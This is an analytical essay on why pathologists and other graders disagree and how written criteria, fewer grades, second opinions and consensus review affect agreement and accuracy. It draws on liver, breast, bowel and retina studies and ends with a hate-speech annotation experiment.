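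van Dooijeweert and colleagues suspect that the reports achieved little because Dutch pathologists were using several different classifications. A laboratory that learns it gives grade III unusually often doesn't learn which threshold to change. But this can't explain the European result, because the kidney pathologists all used the same system.

### When pathologists see a feature differently

Furness and colleagues next asked the participants to grade selected photographs, so that everyone examined the same part of the slide. Kappa rose for some features, which means that part of the earlier disagreement had come from looking in different places. It did not rise for features graded by the area affected. The pathologists had the same picture and the same definition, so they were presumably estimating the area differently. Estimates of extent aren't always this unreliable. Pathologists also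 grade liver fat by its extent, and they usually agree on it better than on other features of fatty liver disease, perhaps because fat is easy to see.

Ballooning in liver cells presents a different problem. Davison, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials*, had three specialists read 678 biopsies from a trial of a drug for steatohepatitis. For ballooning, the weighted kappa between specialists, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.52. But when one specialist reread 400 of the biopsies, the kappa between the two sets of readings was 0.84. That specialist was evidently responding to something consistent in the tissue, though not quite the same thing as the others. The comparison somewhat overstates the specialist's consistency, because the rereading presented each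 patient's biopsies in pairs.

Written criteria may make each pathologist more consistent without making pathologists agree more with each other. In *Effects of interventions on intra- and interobserver agreement*, two pathologists read 65 liver biopsies before and after they reviewed example images and received a scoring sheet with written criteria. Afterwards, each agreed better with their own earlier readings of ballooning, but agreement between the two did not improve for ballooning, inflammation or the diagnosis. Davison and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.18 for ballooning after the training, compared with 0.74 for fat.

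### Drawing a line through a continuum

Many diagnostic categories divide something that varies continuously, and defining the boundary clearly doesn't make cases near it easier to judge. Suppose the abnormality in a set of biopsies is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as positive under the criteria. Two readers know the rule, but each misjudges every biopsy by up to 1 point in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. They can misclassify only biopsies between 4 and 6. The table shows how they would do on the whole set, on a set containing only biopsies between 4 and 6, and on the whole set if the criteria divided it into four equal grades.

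| | Accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biopsies, two categories | 95% | 93% | 0.87 |
| Borderline biopsies only, two categories | 75% | 67% | 0.33 |
| All biopsies, four grades | 85% | 80% | 0.73 |

The readers are equally skilled in all three rows. Written criteria would help if one reader drew the line at 4 and the other at 6, because they could agree to use 5. But once they share a line, the remaining disagreement comes from their misjudgements, which rewriting the definition won't reduce.

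The oesophagus results fit this pattern. Kappa was 0.64 in the first round and 0.61 in the second for high-grade dysplasia, which is at the far end of the scale. It was below 0.2 for the indefinite and low-grade categories, which lie between other categories.

The choice of cases matters just as much. In a study of dysplasia in 125 bowel samples by Jimeno and colleagues, kappa was 0.73 for the whole set, but 0.50 when the researchers left out the many samples without dysplasia (listed in the evidence tables that Dintzis, Raab and colleagues compiled for the College of American Pathologists' guideline *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, 2026). Even criteria that work well on a hospital's ordinary cases could fail to raise agreement much on a set of only unresolved cases, like the one in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*.

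A grading form can at least let pathologists report that a case is near the boundary between two diagnoses. Oster and colleagues report that the breast panel's form let each expert mark a case as borderline and note that they would have wanted a second opinion.

### Words that need further interpretation

Pathologists can also agree on a criterion but disagree about whether a case meets it, as with bowel polyps that have a saw-toothed surface. Some are hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, while others are sessile serrated lesions, which can develop into cancer. In 2019 the World Health Organization simplified the definition of sessile serrated lesions, so a pathologist now needs to find only one crypt, a tube-shaped gland in the bowel lining, whose distortion is "unequivocal".

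Booth, Torlakovic and colleagues (2026), in *Despite simplified diagnostic criteria, intraobserver and interobserver variability remain*, tested 13 specialists on 60 polyps. All 13 considered crypt distortion useful for the diagnosis, yet their kappa was 0.50 in the first round and 0.46 when they read the same polyps five months later. More than 80% of them agreed on 37 polyps, calling 21 sessile serrated lesions and 16 hyperplastic. The other 23 had no such majority for either diagnosis. A single crypt can decide the diagnosis, so two pathologists may examine the whole polyp in the same way and still disagree because they judge one crypt differently.

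After another five months, Booth and colleagues also told the pathologists each polyp's size and where in the bowel it came from, and kappa rose to 0.63. Rereading alone had not helped in the second round, so the extra information probably caused most of the gain. But it can't have made anyone better at recognising a distorted crypt. Pathologists who share a belief about which sizes and sites go with sessile serrated lesions will agree more often when they know a polyp's size and site, whether or not the belief is right for that polyp. Booth and colleagues therefore say that size and site still need proper validation as criteria.

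In *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, Allison, Reisch and colleagues analysed transcripts of 16 hours of meetings, covering 201 cases, at which the breast biopsy panel settled its disagreements. They traced the disagreements to the pathologists, the way the study recorded diagnoses, and the slides. Most of the pathologist-related causes were differences of opinion about whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis, especially atypia.

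More criteria would have helped those experts only by settling how to apply the existing ones. Some apparent disagreements arose instead because somebody misclassified a written description, so the researchers developed a standard electronic form. Others arose because slides were of poor quality or contained too little tissue, which no definition can fix.

A more specific definition may introduce terms that need definitions too. *Standardising the interpretation of liver biopsies in non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* (2019) calls for a consensus definition of "bridging fibrosis", a term that pathologists already use to grade scarring. In breast pathology, van Dooijeweert and colleagues cite a study in which 35 experts had widely different thresholds for comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells inside a duct.

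The Forum for Collaborative Research's *Liver Forum Histology Series* (2020) summarises a meeting whose participants proposed a much stricter definition of ballooning for clinical trials. A pathologist would need to find at least two ballooned cells in two different lobules. A ballooned cell might have to be twice the normal size and contain Mallory bodies (clumps of damaged protein). The participants expected this definition to improve agreement, but also to reduce the number of patients who qualify for trials. A stricter definition turns many doubtful cases into negative ones, much as an instruction to call doubtful lesions "not atypical" does.

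The same summary shows that a doubtful cell can affect whether a patient qualifies for a trial. One patient failed to qualify with a ballooning grade of 0, then had a grade of 1 at a second screening, while all the other grades stayed the same.

### How combining features compounds errors

Stepwise criteria usually combine several judgements, and each adds a chance of error. Suppose that a diagnosis requires four features, and that a pathologist judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A patient who has all four features would receive the diagnosis only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Two such pathologists would agree on any one feature 82% of the time, but on this patient's diagnosis only 55% of the time.

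The mistakes would mostly be missed diagnoses. A patient with three of the four features would wrongly receive the diagnosis about 7% of the time, and a patient with none almost never would. Real errors are not fully independent, because a badly stained slide can cause several wrong judgements at once. If all of the pathologist's errors fell on the same slides, she would judge all four features correctly in 90% of cases.

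*Discordant pathological diagnosis of non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* reports agreement between hospital pathologists and central specialists on real biopsies from 150 patients. They gave the same grade for fat in 62.7% of cases, for inflammation in 51.3% and for ballooning in 48.7%. If these matches were independent, all three grades would match in about 16% of cases. The sum of the three grades matched more often, in 26.7% of cases, because matches tend to occur on the same slides and opposite errors can cancel out in a sum. That is still well below the agreement on any single feature.

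Clinical trials combine even more judgements because they compare biopsies from before and after treatment. The three specialists in Davison and colleagues' study had the following kappas.

| Judgement | Kappa between specialists |
|---|---|
| Fat | 0.61 (weighted) |
| Ballooning | 0.52 (weighted) |
| Scarring | 0.48 (weighted) |
| Inflammation in the lobules | 0.33 (weighted) |
| Diagnosis of steatohepatitis | 0.40 (unweighted) |
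| Steatohepatitis resolved, scarring no worse | 0.40 (unweighted) |
| Scarring improved, steatohepatitis no worse | 0.37 (unweighted) |

The combined judgements have lower kappas than three of the four single features, as we would expect from compounding. However, the two groups of figures aren't directly comparable, because only the single-feature kappas give credit for near misses. Most patients also failed to meet the two treatment endpoints, and kappa is lower when most cases fall into one category. Inflammation had the lowest kappa in the table even though it is a single feature, so a rule that depends on it includes a feature on which agreement is already low.

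Such disagreements can affect both who qualifies for a trial and whether the trial detects an effective drug. At least one of the three specialists judged that 46.3% of the patients in the trial should not have qualified for it. (Three readers who each independently rejected 19% of patients would produce about the same figure.) The trial's original pathologist also reread the biopsies from before treatment, mixed with later ones. When the two readings of the same tissue were compared, 16% of patients appeared to have met the trial's main goal. Davison and colleagues note that the expected benefit in a drug trial for this disease is typically only 10 to 20 percentage points. In their simulations, unreliable readings could reduce the chance of detecting an effective drug from over 90% to 40%.

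A rule for combining features can also reduce disagreement, if pathologists had been combining them differently. In *A scoring system for the diagnosis of non-alcoholic steatohepatitis from liver biopsy* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), 13 Korean pathologists graded 12 features in each of 31 biopsies and then chose between "NASH" (steatohepatitis), "borderline" and "not-NASH". They had detailed criteria for the features but chose the diagnosis by overall judgement. After a consensus meeting, they repeated both steps. Kappa rose from 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36) to 0.33 (0.22 to 0.44), so the gain may be due to chance.

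Lee and colleagues then used nine fixed rules to calculate diagnoses from the second-round feature grades. Kappa between the pathologists' calculated diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. The rules had a small advantage because the researchers excluded four biopsies on which no diagnosis had won a majority. But on the other 27, the pathologists' own diagnoses had a kappa of only about 0.38, calculated from the agreement rates that Lee and colleagues report. Much of the pathologists' disagreement had therefore come from how they weighed the features. Not every rule helped, though, as diagnoses based on the older NAFLD Activity Score had a kappa of 0.40.

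The rule with the highest agreement was the worst at distinguishing the diagnoses. Under this rule, a biopsy counted as steatohepatitis if it had enough fat and either any ballooning or almost any scarring, so only 2% of readings were borderline. Its kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.69, but its area under the curve, a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71. The rule that Lee and colleagues recommend had a kappa of 0.56 and an area of 0.88. They calculated kappa as if graders choosing at random would use the three categories equally often, so a rule that puts most biopsies in one category gets a high kappa.

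Even the 0.88 figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference standard was the majority diagnosis of the same 13 pathologists, and the researchers tested the rules on the biopsies they had used to build them. They say the system needs testing on other cases.

### Would fewer grades help?

In its guideline, the College of American Pathologists advises pathologists who agree poorly on grading to use established, published criteria, which often have fewer grades, and to concentrate on the boundaries that matter for patients. This advice is a "good practice statement", which is less formal than the guideline's two graded recommendations. In a presentation, the College supports it with one study, not named in the slides, in which fewer categories improved agreement.

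The guideline's evidence review wasn't designed to test this advice. Dintzis and colleagues rated the certainty of evidence only for the two recommendations, both of which concern reviewing cases. They also excluded studies that focused on checklists or standardised language, which are among the most likely to show whether written criteria work.

Two studies in their tables compare longer and shorter scales. In Boler and colleagues (2022), observers classified 70 breast needle samples and agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. When the researchers merged "suspicious" and "malignant" into one category, agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.75, which implies that about a third of the disagreements were between those two categories. Merging categories can never reduce the percentage of agreement, because graders who agreed before will still agree, so the rise in kappa is a little more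 informative. Shubhasini and colleagues (2017) compared an eight-category scale with a two-category one, using 100 mouth biopsies. Their two experts agreed poorly on both, though slightly better on the shorter scale.

Merging categories improves measured accuracy in the same mechanical way. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites a study by Fitzgibbons in which pathologists correctly classified two related breast lesions 17% and 58% of the time. When the two counted as one category, the figure was 74%. Accuracy rose only because confusing the two lesions no longer counted as an error. Merging them is reasonable only if doctors would treat both in the same way.

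The advice to concentrate on the boundaries that matter has better support. In a small study by Goyal and colleagues (2016), also in the guideline's tables, kappa was 0.65 for 12 pancreatic cysts with high-grade dysplasia or worse, but 0.03 for eight with milder dysplasia. The oesophagus pathologists also agreed fairly well on high-grade dysplasia, with a kappa of 0.64 in the first round, before anybody refined the criteria. If doctors needed to know only whether a patient had high-grade dysplasia, that figure would be more relevant than the overall kappa of 0.35. But if patients with low-grade dysplasia need monitoring, a scale that groups them with healthy patients would hide the disagreement about who has it and would not tell doctors whom to monitor.

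The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction (IDER) Guideline Update* (2024) records responses from commenters on the draft guideline, some of whom objected to pursuing agreement at all. One wrote that pathologists should try to improve patient care, not agreement, and that there is little evidence that improving agreement improves care. This objection applies especially to shorter scales, since a scale with only one grade would produce perfect agreement.

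Pathologists can also disagree a good deal when a scale has few grades. The oesophagus pathologists already had only two grades of dysplasia, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues describe the variation between pathologists who divide ductal carcinoma in situ into two grades as "at best acceptable". Removing a boundary between grades ends disagreements about that boundary, but the remaining boundaries are as hard to judge as before.

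## What does a second look at a case add?

A laboratory can also have a second pathologist read the slide without changing its criteria. If the two disagree, a third can decide between them. How much accuracy this adds depends on how often each reader is right and on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

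| Each reader is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 48% | 47% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% |

A majority vote among three independent readers improves accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, when each reader is right 79% of the time. At 50% the vote adds nothing, and below 50% it slightly lowers accuracy because wrong verdicts are more likely to form the majority. A hospital that seeks second opinions only on its hardest cases may therefore be using them where a vote helps least.

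The third reader only needs to see cases where the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when they agree. If each reader is right 75% of the time, that is 37.5% of cases.

### When readers make the same mistakes

The formula holds only if one reader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, which isn't true of readers who trained together. Suppose each of the three is still right on 75% of cases, but on 40% of cases their shared training leads them all to the same verdict, right or wrong. Voting can then help only with the other 60%, and the majority is right about 81% of the time instead of 84%. If they agreed on every case, the second and third readers would add nothing.

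Difficult cases have the same effect, even on readers who have never met. Suppose readers are right on 95% of the easy half of cases and 55% of the hard half, for the same 75% average. The majority of three readers will be right on 99% of the easy cases and 57% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. Most of the errors are on the hard cases, where readers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Second opinions on breast biopsies

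Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used real diagnoses to estimate the gain from a second opinion. They combined the 6,900 readings from the breast biopsy study into every possible ordered set of three readers of the same slide, more than 5.1 million sets. If the first two readers agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the final diagnosis was the one that two of the three readers had chosen, or the middle of their three diagnoses if all differed. The three experts' consensus was again the reference standard.

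| Cases that get a second opinion | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those the first reader calls invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those for which the first reader wants one or laboratory policy requires one | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |

Second opinions on every case raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.9%. They also raised agreement between two diagnoses of the same slide from 70.4% (kappa 0.58) with single readings to 79.3% (kappa 0.71) when each diagnosis included second opinions.

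About two thirds of US pathology laboratories have policies on second opinions, and most of these require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer, the strategy in the second row of the table. In the simulation, this strategy did not reduce errors by a statistically significant amount. Single readers had misclassified only 3.9% of the invasive cancers, so there was little to correct. Elmore and colleagues point out that such a policy may still be worthwhile because a mistake about invasive cancer can have serious consequences.

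A policy that also covers atypia and DCIS prevents more errors, but mainly overly severe diagnoses. Single readers gave too severe a diagnosis for 12.9% of the benign cases. This fell to 6.0% when every first diagnosis of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer triggered a second opinion. Cases that the first reader wrongly called benign would not get a second opinion under this policy.

The fall to 6.0% is also smaller than it would be if the pathologists' errors were independent. A benign case ends up with too severe a diagnosis only if the first reader and at least one of the next two are wrong. If each were wrong 12.9% of the time regardless of the others, this would happen in about 3% of cases. The pathologists had not discussed the slides or seen one another's diagnoses, so their errors probably coincided because some benign slides look abnormal to many people.

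Atypia seems to contradict the arithmetic in the opposite direction. The yes-or-no formula predicts no gain, because single readers matched the panel on only 48% of these readings. But atypia lies between milder and more severe diagnoses, and readers erred in both directions, with 35% of readings too mild and 17% too severe. If one reader's diagnosis is too mild, another's is too severe, and the third's is atypia, the middle diagnosis matches the panel's, although only one of the three readers chose it. If the readers' errors were independent, taking the middle diagnosis would be right about 64% of the time.

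In the simulation, more than 34% of atypia diagnoses were still wrong under every strategy. The three readers each gave a different diagnosis in 12% of atypia assessments, and most of those probably became atypia by default. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the tie-breaking rule, which favors middle categories regardless of how accurately the readers interpreted the slide.

Who gives the second opinion also matters. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong 21.5% of the time when they read alone, compared with 26.4% for the others. When these high-volume pathologists gave each other second opinions, their error rate fell to 14.3%. Errors fell most when high-volume pathologists checked the work of the others.

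Pathologists can tell, up to a point, when they need help. They wanted a second opinion in 35% of the readings, most often when they had diagnosed atypia. Errors were less common when they didn't want one, but a second opinion still reduced errors in those cases, though by less. If pathologists get second opinions only when they ask for them, some mistakes they don't suspect will therefore be missed.

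These percentages come from the study's deliberately difficult test set, and each pathologist had one slide per case, whereas in practice they often have several. In a Chinese quality programme, laboratories received actual rather than simulated second opinions. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection of ER, PR* reports how 41 laboratories stained and interpreted 11 breast cancer sections for two hormone receptors (ER and PR) and a marker of cell growth (Ki-67), with reference values from three other centres. After second interpretations, misclassification fell by 12.20% for ER, 17.07% for PR and 4.88% for Ki-67. These figures equal five, seven and two laboratories out of 41, so they are probably differences in the share of laboratories that erred. Errors also fell in the simulation, but the programme had no comparison group that reinterpreted its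 slides without a second opinion.

### Knowing the first verdict

No reader in the breast simulation knew another reader's diagnosis. In practice, a second pathologist often knows the first one's diagnosis, although about half of the pathologists in the study said they usually conceal theirs when they ask for a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues did not measure how knowing the first diagnosis affects the result.

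In an invented example, three readers are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The second reader sees the first reader's verdict, and when she would have disagreed, she adopts it half the time. The third reader judges independently, and only when the first two differ.

| | Second reader is blind | Second reader sees the verdict and often gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First two readers agree | 62.5% | 81.3% |
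| Cases that need a third reader | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| Final verdict is right | 84.4% | 79.7% |

The second arrangement halves the gain in accuracy, from 9.4 percentage points to 4.7, because the second reader questions only half as many of the first reader's errors. It also needs half as many third opinions, and it looks better to anyone who measures only agreement.

The example doesn't account for any useful information the second reader might get from the first verdict. That information would help most when the first reader has found a small abnormality and can show where it is, and least when both readers are judging the same visible feature.

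### Reaching consensus on every case

Researchers who need a single diagnosis for each patient often combine independent readings with discussion. *Interobserver agreement in dysplasia grading (2015)* describes a three-stage procedure for grading abnormal cells in the lining of the mouth. Two pathologists from a pool of four independently scored adjacent tissue sections from each of 846 patients. If they disagreed, a third independently reviewed both sections. If no two of the three agreed, the pathologists met in person to decide the diagnosis.

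The first two pathologists agreed on 69.9% of cases. The third produced a majority in another 22.8%, and the meetings settled the remaining 7.3%. The paper describes this as a 30% increase in diagnostic agreement.

But the procedure was bound to end in full agreement, because it continued until the pathologists had a consensus. They would have reached a consensus on every patient even if they had ignored the tissue and each picked one of four grades at random. Two of them would have agreed on 25% of cases, a third would have matched one or the other on half of the rest (37.5% of all cases), and a meeting would have settled the remaining 37.5%.

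Before the review, kappa between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, so the chance that a case reached the third stage must have depended partly on which pathologists read it first. Nobody looked again at the about 591 cases on which the first two agreed, so any errors they shared remained.

The procedure is still useful, because a clinical trial has to assign each patient a diagnosis, and a vote followed by a discussion is likely to be better than one person's opinion. But to measure how much better, the researchers would have needed evidence from outside the procedure, such as which lesions later became cancer.

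### What discussion finds that a vote misses

Eye specialists have compared single readings, votes and discussion on the same images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-point scale from none to proliferative, the most severe. The earliest sign is often a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel that appears as a red dot.

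In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then reviewed every image they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached full consensus. Each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the images that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had caught 88%.

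The discussions changed the majority's grade on 113 images, and on 97 of these the new grade was more severe. One specialist may have noticed a lesion that the other two missed and pointed it out in the discussion, whereas a vote would have overruled her.

However, the comparison is biased toward discussion because the discussions produced the reference standard. A fairer test of voting uses the grades of three general ophthalmologists who saw the same photographs but took no part in the discussions.

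| Moderate or worse disease | Three ophthalmologists, average | Their majority | Majority expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased images caught | 75.5% | 83.8% | 85% |
| False alarms among the other images | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Voting recovered nearly as many missed cases as it would have if the ophthalmologists' errors had been independent, but it did not reduce false alarms. The last column is approximate because it applies the yes-or-no formula to a five-point scale, but the difference between 1.9% and 0.1% is too large for the approximation to explain.

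The two kinds of error have different causes. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common reason for the difference was a missed microaneurysm (36%), and different readers will miss different ones. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on a lens, that can look like disease. The same speck of dust appears in many photographs and can mislead several readers at once.

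In a further 16%, the question was whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide between a mild and a moderate grade. Of the majority's 31 false alarms, 20 were on images with a consensus grade of mild. Those readers had found some disease but graded it too severely, and adding more readers with the same habits would not have corrected the errors.

The specialists' discussions also changed the criteria. At first they differed on the boundaries between grades, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions within the existing scale. When grading swelling of the central retina, a related condition, some counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision and others only within one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) They settled on one disc diameter and reassessed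 the affected images. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than is usual in everyday practice.

In *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019) tested whether a written rubric helps a grading panel. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images and resolved their disagreements. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely, with each member reviewing the disputed images in turn until the panel agreed. Two of the remote panels discussed only overall severity, while the other two also used a rubric that covered individual features.

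The panels with the rubric reached consensus in fewer rounds, but their final grades were not clearly closer to those of the panel that met in person. Agreement with that panel (kappa) was 0.921 and 0.963 for the two rubric panels, and 0.948 and 0.943 for the two panels without the rubric. The gap between the two rubric panels was larger than the gap between the two methods' averages.

This experiment left little room for improvement, since all the kappas were above 0.9 and were calculated in a way that penalizes near misses only lightly. The in-person panel was also only another group of graders, so the result measures agreement between groups rather than accuracy. Still, a rubric that reduces the number of rounds is useful when specialists are paid by the hour.

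### Double reading of mammograms

The best-known example of a routine second look is double reading in breast screening, where two radiologists examine the same mammogram. Elmore and colleagues cite earlier studies that associate double reading with higher cancer detection rates.

A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because accuracy also depends on what happens when the radiologists disagree. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and ten have cancer. Suppose also that each radiologist catches 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women for further tests, and that their errors are independent.

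| Rule for recalling a woman | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist decides | 80% | 5% | 94.9% |
| Either of two says recall | 96% | 9.8% | 90.3% |
| Both must say recall | 64% | 0.3% | 99.4% |
| A third decides if two differ | 90% | 0.7% | 99.2% |

The rule that catches the most cancers has the lowest accuracy, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer and accuracy therefore mostly reflects false alarms. The rule with the highest accuracy misses more than a third of cancers. A screening programme would want to count missed cancers and false alarms separately. It would also need to state how it resolves disagreements between radiologists before anyone could say what the second one contributed.

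Whorms and colleagues studied a different kind of second reading, in which specialists at a cancer centre reviewed breast images that patients had brought from elsewhere. According to *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection in Patients*, the specialists disagreed with the original interpretation in 16% of cases, which changed the patient's care in 7% and led to the detection of additional cancers in 4%.

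The additional cancers are better evidence than the disagreements because they are findings about the patients, not just differences of opinion. But the patients were at a specialist cancer centre, where additional cancers are much more common than among women at routine screening. The second readers also had more specialised training than many of the first readers. In a screening programme, a second reading by an equally skilled colleague would probably find far fewer additional cancers.

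### The evidence behind case review in pathology

In its 2026 guideline, the College of American Pathologists strongly recommends that pathologists develop procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements and possible errors and to improve care. It also strongly recommends reviewing cases in time to benefit the patient. Under its good practice statements, laboratories should document their procedures, monitor the results periodically and take steps to improve poor agreement. The recommendation to develop review procedures no longer includes the word "selected" before "cases", as it did in the previous edition, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology (2015)*.

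The College's teaching presentation describes the ideal reviewer as independent and at least as expert as the first pathologist. The review should happen before the diagnosis becomes final, so that the patient's record contains only the corrected version. Reported error rates range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on which cases laboratories review and how they review them.

The College of American Pathologists bases the first recommendation on 52 studies, 40 of them retrospective, and the second on 35, 28 of them retrospective. None is a randomised trial, and the College rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as moderate. For the first recommendation, 34 studies report how often a reviewer agreed or disagreed with the original diagnosis, but only nine report accuracy or a related measure, such as sensitivity.

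A disagreement rate measures how often a second look changes a diagnosis, but not how often the change is right. *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* (Minig, Bosch and colleagues, 2019) is a typical example. A specialist at a Spanish cancer centre reviewed the diagnoses of 259 women referred by other hospitals. The review found a major discrepancy, one that would change treatment, in 18 women (6.9%) and a minor one in 69 (26.6%).

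Some of the minor discrepancies were omissions rather than errors of judgement. In 25 of the women with ovarian or endometrial cancer, the original report did not give the tumour's grade. The centre also used additional laboratory stains in 182 of the 259 cases, so its pathologists may sometimes have had evidence that the original pathologist lacked. A second specialist checked a case only if the first specialist had found a discrepancy, so the review would have missed any error that the centre shared with the referring hospital.

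The centre's pathologists each had more than 20 years of experience with these cancers and were probably right more often than the referring hospitals, but Minig and colleagues had no outside reference standard to confirm this. Their results support the advice on timing more directly. Eight of the 18 women with major discrepancies had finished treatment before they sought the second opinion, so the new diagnosis came too late to change it.

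One analysis in the College's evidence tables does check diagnoses against later surgical results. Gerhard and colleagues (2015) pooled 7,154 fine-needle thyroid samples and compared two ways of following up the first diagnosis. A second opinion on the original sample was accurate in 67.4% of the cases where surgery later provided tissue, while a diagnosis from a fresh needle sample was accurate in 56.0%. This suggests that having a better reader review the original sample can give a more accurate diagnosis than taking a new one.

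However, that comparison included only patients who had surgery, and doctors are more likely to operate when a diagnosis looks suspicious. It also compares a second opinion with a second sample rather than with the first opinion, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the second opinion added. The College's reviewers scored the analysis 2 out of 11 for quality.

Even a correct change may make little practical difference. In a study of 502 breast biopsies by Soofi and colleagues (2015), which is also in the College's tables, expert reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 104 cases and considered 40 of those disagreements important enough to affect care. Care is known to have changed for 15 of those 40 patients, and the researchers lost track of the other 25.

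### Separating the criteria from the second look

The FLIP experiment introduced criteria and a second look together. The retina specialists also combined the two, rewriting their definitions while reviewing disputed images.

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of written criteria from the effect of a second look. Researchers randomly assign graders to four groups, which all grade the same cases. Two groups receive written criteria and two do not. Within each pair, one group's first verdicts are final, while the other group's cases get a second look under a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the groups have the following accuracies.

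| | One look | Second look |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 60% | 66% |
| Criteria | 72% | 74% |

In the full table, a second look adds 6 percentage points without the criteria and 2 with them. The criteria add 12 points when graders look once and 8 when they look twice. A study that gave graders the criteria between two readings would measure only the 60% (one look, no criteria) and the 74% (two looks, with criteria), and might attribute the whole 14-point difference to the criteria.

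The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the criteria, 8 − 12 = −4 points, or equivalently between the two effects of the second look, 2 − 6. A negative interaction means the remedies overlap, perhaps because graders who work through a list of features have already caught some of the oversights a second look would catch. If the remedies did not affect each other, the bottom right cell would be 78% (60 + 12 + 6). If it were 82%, the interaction would be +4 and each remedy would work better alongside the other.

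Under the majority formula, the interaction between criteria and a second look can be positive or negative. Suppose the second look is a vote among three independent readers, and criteria raise each reader's accuracy from 48% to 75%. The criteria then add 27 points for a single reader but 37 for the majority, which rises from 47% to 84%, so the interaction is about +10 points. Voting doesn't help readers who are wrong more than half the time until something corrects their threshold. But if readers start at 75% and criteria raise them to 90%, a single reader gains 15 points and the majority gains 13. The interaction is then about −2 points, because the majority has less room to improve.

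An interaction measured on easy cases may therefore have the opposite sign on hard ones. It may also depend on who takes the second look.

The retinopathy experiment with remote panels covers half of such a design. All of its panels re-examined disputed images, but only some had a feature rubric, so it isolates the rubric's effect when there is a second look. It doesn't show how the rubric would affect specialists who grade each image only once.

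Completing the design takes many graders. If the four groups are the same size and their results are equally variable, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of the criteria, so measuring the interaction as precisely would take four times as many graders. A study large enough to show that criteria help may therefore be much too small to show whether they make a second look unnecessary.

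## Do explicit criteria and re-review help people who grade text?

An experiment on grading hate speech covers the half of the two-by-two design without re-review. The researchers randomly chose which graders received full written criteria, and everyone graded alone and only once.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recruited 60 adults in the UK through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and split them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from an older collection in which three people had labelled each one. Röttger and colleagues wanted posts that people would disagree about, so they chose only those with a two-to-one split, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against.

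The first group gave a personal opinion. The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using a one-sentence definition. It required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members. The third group answered the same question with detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria in one sentence | 72.5% | 0.15 |
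| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Graders who had the one-sentence definition agreed with each other no better than graders who gave their own opinions, and the disagreements within each group were about much the same posts. A grader who reads that hate speech is abusive still has to decide what is abusive, and probably relies on what she finds hateful.

The full guidelines may not explain all of the third group's result. Its instructions also included a request for objective judgements and a warning to disregard personal feelings, neither of which appears in the instructions that Röttger and colleagues print for the second group. But these two additions seem very unlikely to account for the whole rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

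### Agreement without an answer key

The experiment didn't measure accuracy, because nobody had established which posts were hate speech. The older majority votes can't serve as the correct answers. In the third group, the agreement rate and kappa imply that graders gave one of the two labels to about 83% of the posts, whereas the older votes had divided the posts evenly. The graders therefore matched those votes on at most about two thirds of the posts, although they matched one another on 94%. Either the older votes or the new labels are wrong about many posts, or "hateful" meant different things to the two sets of people.

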